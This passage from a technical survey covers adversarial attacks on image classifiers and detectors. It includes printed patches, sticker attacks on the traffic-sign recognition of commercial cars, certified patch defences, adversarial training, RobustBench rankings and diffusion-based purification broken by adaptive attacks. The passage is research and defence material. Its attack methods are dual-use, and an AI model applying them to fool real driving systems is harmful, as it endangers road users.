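Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 flat images in simulation, each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, Inception v3 gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. For 200 textures on simulated objects, the average was 83.4%, though some scored much lower. They also 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and recognised it as a turtle in two. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 and got it right in ten. These were white-box attacks, and an attack that must work under a wider range of conditions generally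 needs a larger perturbation.

### Patches and their objectives

If the perturbation has to grow anyway, the attacker can give up on hiding it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, changed only a small region but put no limit on how much its pixels could change. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a photograph of 224 by 224, and under the ℓ∞ norm it may use the largest change possible. The patch p solves

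$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P\big(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\big]$$

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after transformation t. This is EOT with an extra average over images, so one patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. A printed "toaster" patch next to a banana made the classifier VGG16 report a toaster with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster had much less effect. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier, which has to pick one label for a scene with several objects, learns to pick the most salient one, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. On a phone app whose model they had not used, the patch worked only when it filled a significant part of the image.

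A detector can report several objects in one image, so the attacker's objective changes. To hide an object, the attacker has to push the confidence of every box on it below the detector's threshold. If three boxes on a stop sign have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector still reports the sign unless all three fall below 0.5. The attack therefore minimises the highest or average confidence among these boxes. To make a false object appear, the attacker needs only one box with the chosen label at the chosen place, so the attack maximises that box's confidence.

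Patterns designed for classifiers often fail on detectors. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), two standard detectors recognised stop signs that another group had designed to fool a classifier. That group had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. Two months after this paper, some of the same researchers published stop signs that did fool detectors.

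### Published attacks on commercial cars

Most later tests used detectors that researchers can download. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and the fourth recognised both. They don't say which car produced which result.

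Researchers tested the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in the physical world: RP₂, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the people who had developed them. They computed each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and put the printed stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, driving three times for each at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign.

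The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE, which had the highest published rate and had once fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle, fooled none of the four vehicles tested.

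Wang, Xie and colleagues think that the cars' memory may be a major reason. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. A hiding attack on such a car has to work without a break, since one successful detection is enough for the car to store the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. If the car has m chances to store a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, the success rates for the whole approach are

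$$\text{hiding: } x^m \qquad\qquad \text{appearing: } 1-(1-x)^m$$

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these values are 3% and 97%, although both attacks fool the detector in half the frames. The researchers applied a version of this formula to their outdoor measurements of each attack against the detector it was designed for.

| Attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Successful combinations on cars | Frames fooled, white-box | Estimate for whole approach, white-box |
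|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ does badly in the last column mainly because it fooled the detector in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. On six detectors not used in the attacks, the average fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% for the whole approach.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that showed no memory also resisted every attack. The formula also treats the chances as independent, so it overestimates how hard it is to hide the sign if an attack that works in one frame is likely to work in the next. Driving slowly also helped the cars resist the attacks, because it gave them more chances to store the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph.

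An earlier simulation study by five of the same six researchers, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), had a similar result. Five attacks with an average success of about 45% against detectors never made a simulated car run a stop sign. The software tracked signs from frame to frame, and the attacks were weakest at the distances that mattered for braking. At 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames under the SIB attack.

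### Newer claims of better transfer

Papers published since then report better transfer, but none of them tested commercial cars. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimise one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting each detector's weight during training. Their loss combines the average confidence of the detected objects with a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the patch smooth enough to print. They measure mean average precision (mAP), a detection score on which lower means a stronger attack. On SSD, the only one of their three test detectors that they hadn't used to compute the patch, mAP was 56.9% with a plain grey patch, 37.5% with the best earlier attack and 32.1% with theirs, though the earlier patch was computed on only one detector. They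 also tested printed patches outdoors and ran tests in a driving simulator, but they show these results only as pictures, without success rates.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from at most 1.5 metres away. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of photographs against the classifier used to compute it, and in 43.3% to 51.7% against three others. They had picked the signs that transferred best in digital tests, and they cropped the photographs before classification, so no detector had to find the sign.

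Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, designed a patch that stays harmless until a trigger appears, such as coloured light or a nearby traffic cone. They tested it with an unmanned ground vehicle. This is closer to driving than a phone on a tripod, but it is not a commercial sign-recognition system.

### Finding, masking and certifying

Defences built for small perturbations offer little protection from patches, whose pixel changes far exceed a budget of 8/255. A more natural defence is to find the patch and cover it. Early versions smoothed or blanked regions with unusually strong edges or influence on the output. This works on patches that were not designed to evade it, but Chiang and colleagues, in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), broke two such defences with simple white-box attacks that took the cleaning step into account.

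A certified defence avoids having to recognise the patch. *PatchCleanser* (2021) works with any image classifier and uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever a patch of the assumed size lies, at least one mask covers it completely:

1. The program classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer.
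3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no single patch of the assumed size can change the result. At least one mask covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the predictions can't all match on a wrong one. A wrong minority label can't pass step 2 either, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the prediction from the mask that covers the patch passes step 2.

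On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and certified correct answers for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The guarantee does not cover larger patches or several separate ones. Certification also adds computation, since 36 mask positions give 630 pairs to check for each image. The ring used by Ji and colleagues is difficult for this method because a single rectangular mask that covers it would also cover the sign.

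Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that a car that remembers signs defeats a hiding attack if its defence works at any one of the moments when it could store the sign. Against an appearing attack, the defence has to work at every such moment, so memory makes these attacks harder to defend against.

### Patches made with diffusion models

Bright, noisy patches attract attention, so some attackers use a generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. They change the noise or latents from which a diffusion model produces the patch, rather than changing its pixels directly. To find the change, they backpropagate the attack's loss through the generator, and they limit the change so that the patch stays close to what the generator would normally produce. *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach, using diffusion models to make patches that attack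 detectors.

Restricting the search to natural pictures probably weakens the attack. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, NPAP, which uses an older type of image generator, reduced detectors' average mAP to 42.7%, while an unrestricted patch reduced it to 32.1%. The two patches were made using different surrogate models, so the restriction does not account for the whole gap.

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2024), Sato and colleagues attacked detectors without using gradients. They asked text-to-image models for stop signs missing essential features, such as the shape, the colour or the word, and detectors often still reported a stop sign where people saw none. A Tesla Model 3 recognised 73% of the printed pictures as stop signs, far above the success rate of the hiding attacks on commercial cars. This fits the argument that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones.

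### When the model receives a file

Attacks on diffusion generators mostly don't have to work through a camera. An artist who perturbs a picture saves it as a file, and a person who edits it or trains a model on it usually loads a copy of that file. Unknown angles, lighting and lenses matter only when someone uses a photograph of a print or a canvas instead.

The remaining distortions are mainly compression and resizing. If a program shrinks a picture from 2,048 pixels across to 512, each new pixel averages a block of sixteen, and a chessboard pattern of +8 and −8 cancels out completely. Distance has the same effect, but there are only a few common sizes and file formats, so the artist can simulate them in EOT. Compression can still remove a perturbation, especially if someone chooses the settings for that purpose.

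The artist also has to keep the perturbation small, because a conspicuous patch would spoil the artwork, whereas a sticker on a road sign can be conspicuous as long as drivers ignore it. The usual way to handle the generator's random noise is again to average the loss over many noise samples.

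## Adversarial training and what it costs

A small perturbation covers the whole image, so a defender can't mask it like a patch that sits in one place, and the classifier itself has to become less sensitive to it. Adversarial training tries to achieve this by perturbing training images to fool the network and teaching it the correct labels for them. It is the most widely studied defence for classifiers, but training takes several times as much computation and the classifier becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

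### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small. Bartoldson and colleagues write the goal, which goes back to Mądry and colleagues, as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. The training program approximates the inner maximum with PGD. On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255, one training step runs as follows:

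1. The program takes a batch of one or two thousand labelled images and adds a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. It runs ten steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255, which raise the loss while the weights stay fixed.
3. It computes the loss on the perturbed images, using the correct labels, and moves the weights a small step to lower it.
4. It discards the perturbations, since the network has now changed and the next batch needs new ones.

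The two-pixel classifier from the start of this report shows what a network learns from adversarial training. It gives the image (0.5, 0.4) a "cat" score of 3x₁ − 2x₂ = 0.7. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, an attacker can lower the score most by changing the image to (0.4, 0.5), which scores 0.2. The drop of 0.5 is the budget times the summed sizes of the weights, 0.1 × (3 + 2). Larger weights therefore let the attacker lower the score further, so adversarial training keeps a weight large only if it helps the classifier more than it helps the attacker.

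This also suggests why accuracy suffers. Suppose a pixel averages 0.51 in pictures of cats and 0.49 in pictures of dogs. Alone it is weak evidence, but a few thousand such pixels together could identify most cats. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, can lower the pixel in a cat picture from 0.51 to 0.479, which now suggests a dog. A network that trains on such pictures learns to ignore the pixel, so it can't use that evidence on clean pictures either. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* and concluded that some trade-off is unavoidable.

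Each PGD step needs one pass forward through the network and one pass back to the pixels, so training with ten steps takes roughly ten times as much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues put the figure at nine. The attack steps take a little less compute than ordinary training steps because they don't need to compute gradients for the weights.

Training with a single attack step takes far less computation than training with several, but it can fail completely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the two approaches at four perturbation budgets on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. At the smallest budget, a one-step method called N-FGSM reached 22.68% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 23.78% for ten-step training. At the largest, it reached 0.00%, against 4.13%. The network had learned to resist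 single-step attacks but remained vulnerable to multi-step ones, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Adding a penalty to prevent this raised the robust accuracy of one-step training to 3.46%.

### TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on perturbed images. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that errors under attack come in two kinds. The network gets some images wrong anyway, and it gets others right but places them so close to a boundary that an attack can push them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

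$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the network gives a cat picture 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and an attack changes this to 60% and 40%. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the setting Bartoldson and colleagues use, the second term is 1.13, about ten times the first. With β = 0.1, it would be only 0.02. Only the first term penalises wrong answers, because the second ignores the correct label. A network that gives the same wrong probabilities before and after an attack has a divergence of zero.

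RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, illustrates the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model from the TRADES paper has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%. Mądry and colleagues' model, which has the same architecture, scores 87.14% and 44.04%. The TRADES model's clean accuracy is therefore about two points lower and its robust accuracy nine points higher, though it was tested with a slightly smaller perturbation budget, 0.031 instead of 8/255.

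### Training images from diffusion models

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is plenty for an ordinary classifier but few for a robust one. A robust network has to classify an image correctly even when every pixel may change by a small amount, and it can learn to do this for its training images but still fail on new ones. In 2019 researchers began adding photographs from other collections to the training set. Since 2021 many have used pictures from diffusion models instead.

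Researchers train a diffusion model on the 50,000 images and use it to generate millions more. If the model generates images by class, the requested class serves as the label. Otherwise, an ordinary classifier labels the images. The researchers then run adversarial training as before on a mixture of real and generated images.

RobustBench's entries for one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, show how much generated training images helped. A 2021 model trained with a million of them reached a robust accuracy of 60.73%. Another model from that year used 100 million and reached 63.38%. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reached 67.31% with only 20 million images from a better generator. Other details of training changed too, but image quality seems to have mattered more than quantity.

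Bartoldson and colleagues trained one model on generated images alone. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, beating the previous record-holder, a 2023 model trained partly on real images. The generator had learned from the real training set, so the classifier still depended on those photographs indirectly.

### The predicted ceiling

Given such gains, one might expect more computing to finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and used seven generators or generator settings with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Their main formula is

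$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. (This β is an exponent and has nothing to do with the weight in TRADES.) The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E′ is what would remain with infinite amounts of both. B′ and E′ depend on the FID, so worse pictures raise the floor and make each additional picture less useful.

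When the generated images are good, ten times as much computing is best used to train a network about three times as large on a little over three times as many images. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same computing budget as the 2023 record, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network, which had 267 million. With a larger budget and 300 million different generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy (given as 74% in their abstract) and 93.68% clean accuracy.

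But the same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing power. Reaching human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. Extrapolating that far can't be precise, and all the networks came from one family of architectures, but the result is still good evidence that scaling up current methods won't be enough on its own.

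To find out where the ceiling comes from, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images, and the three people then labelled the clean versions. On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than for the clean versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

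The estimate of about 10% mentioned earlier is therefore an average error rate, and part of it comes from CIFAR-10 images, only 32 pixels across, that people misread even without an attack. The researchers also used a stricter test that counted an image as invalid if at most one of the four raters chose its original label and none chose it with confidence. By that test, 727 images, or 7.3% of the full set, no longer fitted their label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. For example, a picture of a horse had come to look like another animal. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

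Ratings from three members of the team that ran the study are weak evidence for a claim about human vision, and the two 90% figures may agree partly by chance.

### The record on RobustBench

*RobustBench* (2021) introduced the ranking because researchers kept overestimating the robustness of their own defences. It tests every model with AutoAttack and also accepts results from outside adaptive attacks, each designed for a single defence. To keep the standard test meaningful, the project restricts which models can enter. According to Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, which copies the project's documentation, a model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input and classify without random choices or an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often hinder gradient attacks without making the network much more robust.

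The current record shows that the rules don't catch everything. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a CIFAR-10 model with 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy as the most robust on the list. That model is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an addition called MeanSparse. The method, described in *MeanSparse* (2024), adds operators to a trained network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their averages. This barely changes the output for clean images and is meant to block small perturbations. It may also leave flat regions where the gradient is no use to an attacker.

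RobustBench also lists a lower "best known" figure for this model, 73.10%. It comes from AutoAttack's two PGD variants combined with BPDA, a technique that swaps an operation with an uninformative gradient for a smooth substitute while the attack computes its direction. The unmodified network stands at 73.71% and ranks first. The other MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10 and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table follow the same pattern:

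| Dataset and network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each time, AutoAttack shows an improvement of one to two points, but the adaptive attack shows a small loss. MeanSparse comes first in Bunzel's ranking because the ranking uses only AutoAttack results.

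No newer model has taken the lead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10, and Bunzel notes in July 2026 that the most recent model on RobustBench dates from 2024. This may mean that progress has slowed, or only that fewer people submit their models.

On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the top RobustBench model in Bunzel's list has 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. It also uses MeanSparse, on a transformer called Swin-L, so its AutoAttack figure deserves the same suspicion. MeanSparse probably makes little difference here, though. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% robust accuracy for a Swin-L without it, but the sample of 1,000 images is too small to distinguish the two results.

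The best ImageNet result probably comes from AdvXL, which is not on the list. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes how AdvXL applies adversarial training to DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned images from the web. A large vision transformer trained this way beat the earlier AutoAttack records by 11.4 percentage points for the ℓ∞ norm, 14.2 for the ℓ2 norm and 12.9 for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all the changes. The ℓ∞ result would exceed the list's 62.12% if the earlier record was above 50.7%. More real data therefore seems to help robust training on ImageNet, much as generated data did on CIFAR-10.

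### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but rarely the accuracy the same network would have had with ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the gap between clean accuracy and the accuracy of ordinary models for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table gives average clean accuracy and the average gap, in percentage points, to three ordinary models: the best one for that dataset, one with the same or a similar architecture, and one with exactly the same architecture.

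| Test | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

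The gap to the best ordinary model reflects more than the accuracy lost to robustness, since the best models also use newer designs. The architecture comparison is fairer, but Bunzel found references for 184 models and had to approximate 94 of those references. For WideResNet-70-16, for example, the table uses the 95.34% accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Only ten of the 38 CIFAR-100 models had an exact match, and restricting the comparison to these narrows the average gap by 3.5 points. All the ImageNet matches are exact, so the ImageNet gap of 8.52 points is the most trustworthy of the four. Some chart captions give accuracies that contradict the paper's tables, which is another reason to treat small differences with caution.

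Even exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary accuracies come from published results with their own training recipes, and many of the robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on millions of additional images. Ordinary networks might also have gained from those images, in which case adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by more than the table shows.

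The best robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 average 93.65% on clean images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. They therefore make about thirteen times as many errors on those images. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust are still 21 points behind.

Combining two networks can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which RobustBench also lists, mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and a more accurate ordinary one, and needs no new training. On CIFAR-100, it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. It therefore gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, as measured with an adaptive attack. Although theory may require some trade-off, single networks evidently lose more clean accuracy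 than they have to.

### Changes the network did not train on

Adversarial training protects best against the kinds of perturbation used in training. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 can change all of them by about 2/255 each, well within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It can also change a single value by 0.5, which is about sixteen times that budget and so far larger than any change used in ℓ∞ training. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes testing each model under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms at several budgets, because a model that scores well on one test may be weak on another.

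Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate under some natural changes, such as fog. The RobustBench documentation includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. A standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks from 2019 and 2020 classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog lowers contrast smoothly across the whole picture, unlike the fine-grained perturbations used in adversarial training. According to the same documentation, adversarial training still helps on average across many kinds of corruption, including blur and noise.

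In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found something similar with coloured geometric masks laid over photographs. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 networks on masked images made them robust to masks of new shapes, but not to masks in new colours.

The same study tests whether more ordinary training data can replace adversarial training. It compares 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on six groups of visible changes, such as masks, inserted objects, corruptions and artistic styles. In the fitted trend, ten times as much training data lowers the average success rate of these changes by 3.2 percentage points, from about 36% to 23% over the whole range. Ten times as many parameters lower it by 13.4 points, but the larger models also tended to have more data, so the two effects overlap. DINOv2-G, trained without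 labels on carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, at 10.3%. None of the changes used the model's gradient, and several don't depend on the model at all, so the results can't show that large, ordinarily trained models resist PGD.

Many of the models in that study are versions of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into lists of numbers, or embeddings, so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". Most CLIP models did worse than expected from the amount of their training data, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of captioned images from the web.

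Adversarial training can make such encoders more robust, but it needs a different target, because an encoder has no fixed list of labels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned the image encoder φ to keep the embedding of a perturbed picture close to the one that the original encoder φ₀ gives the clean picture:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

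This requires no labels or captions. Because the new embeddings stay near the old ones, a language model that already works with the original encoder can use the robust version without retraining.

### Robust models and human categories

In the human study on CIFAR-10, robust networks and people sometimes made the same mistake on an attacked image, which might suggest that they recognise images in roughly the same way. Reznik and colleagues ran a harder test of this on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. They used BigGAN, a non-diffusion image generator, to make pictures that two of the classifiers labelled differently, each with high confidence. For example, one might label a picture "lion" and the other "golden retriever". A gradient-free search adjusted the generator's input until the two classifiers disagreed in this way. Sixty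 people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures, and each picture received ten judgements.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made with it, about what guessing would achieve. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases. The design partly explains the first result. The two classifiers behind each picture always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any person's choice, and the average over all four has to be 50%. A classifier that drew its boundaries much as people do would still have scored well above 50%, and none did.

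A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures came from only eight categories and were selected for being contentious, so disagreement on ordinary photographs is presumably much smaller. Still, the gap shows that a network can classify images consistently under small changes and yet categorise them differently from people.

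## Removing perturbations with a diffusion model, and testing whether that works

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so a defender has to repeat it for every new network. Purification instead cleans each image before an unchanged classifier processes it. Diffusion models look well suited to this because they are trained to remove noise. (People also use them to strip the protective perturbations that artists add to pictures, but here the person cleaning the image owns the classifier.) The early results were excellent, but much of the reported robustness disappeared once attackers correctly computed the gradient of the whole system.

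### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradient if adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient doesn't lead to them. The two-pixel classifier from earlier outputs "cat" for the image (0.5, 0.4) because its score, 3x₁ − 2x₂, is above zero. If its owner first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to either pixel leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But rounding barely changes the classifier, so an attacker can still succeed by moving the image to (0.34, 0.56), which rounds to (0.3, 0.6), scores −0.3 and becomes "dog".

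Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the technique behind the lower MeanSparse figures, avoids this problem. In this example, the attack rounds the pixels as usual but computes the gradient as if rounding left them unchanged, which gives the same gradient as before, (3, −2).

Random defences also mask the gradient, because a direction that works for one random draw may not work for the next. The attacker then averages the gradient over many draws using expectation over transformation (EOT), the method used to make printed adversarial objects work from many angles. Very long computations and ordinary programming errors can also make the gradient vanish or explode.

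Masking turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. Its attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Since then, researchers have expected a new defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how it works.

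Even so, the problem keeps recurring. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan gave a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, made predictions from several of its layers, and combined them with a voting rule that limits the influence of any one prediction. Without adversarial training, they reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above that of the leading adversarially trained network. Perturbations computed against the defence also looked like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of true robustness.

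A few months later, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Florian Tramèr found that the random noise and the voting rule were masking the gradient. Their adaptive attacks lowered robust accuracy from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both.

### DiffPure

The best-known diffusion purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It needs an ordinary classifier and a finished diffusion model for the same kind of picture:

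1. The program adds Gaussian noise to the image with the forward formula, up to a chosen time t* on SDEdit's scale from 0 to 1.
2. It runs the reverse process from t* back to 0, which removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.
3. It passes the result to the classifier.

The first two steps resemble SDEdit but add less noise. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1, or 100 of the usual 1,000 steps. With pixel values between −1 and 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, and the forward formula shrinks the largest permitted perturbation to about 0.06. The noise is therefore only about five times as large as the perturbation, compared with more than fifty times at step 500.

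More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys what the classifier needs. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images get steadily closer as noise is added. They also bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

$$\|\hat x - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma$$

where δ is the perturbation, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on t*. The bound explains why t* should stay small, since the last two terms grow with it. But it can't show that purification removes the perturbation, because the full length of δ remains on the right-hand side whatever t* is.

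They chose t* by experiment. Increasing it from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.03% to 89.02% but raised robust accuracy under a BPDA attack from 77.43% to 81.40%. A t* of 0.5 worked well for a classifier that detects eyeglasses in larger photographs of faces, with a budget of 16/255, probably because glasses on a large face stay visible under much more noise than the details of a tiny picture.

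DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier reached 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 test images under a version of AutoAttack adapted to use gradients through the purifier. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data reached 65.24%. DiffPure was also robust to different kinds of perturbation. With a smaller classifier and an ℓ2 budget of 1, it had 70.9% robust accuracy, compared with 19.2% for a network adversarially trained for the ℓ∞ norm.

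### Better gradients

DiffPure's design makes the gradient hard to compute. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that DiffPure runs a deep denoiser hundreds of times, so the gradient has to pass through thousands of layers, where it can vanish or explode. The gradient also varies with the noise. The usual way of computing a gradient keeps every intermediate result in memory, so memory use grows with the number of denoising steps.

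Nie and colleagues had avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation alongside the reverse process. The result is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the gradient through a shortened version of the purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and used that gradient to attack the full purifier. The gradient is approximate, but it made the attack much stronger. PGD with EOT reduced robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used the adjoint method.

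Kang and colleagues kept the full process but saved only the intermediate images. Their program then works backwards one short segment at a time, recomputing the segment, taking the gradient through it and freeing the memory. They also added a loss that pushes the partly denoised image away from its noised counterpart at the same time step, giving the attack a signal that doesn't have to pass through the whole chain.

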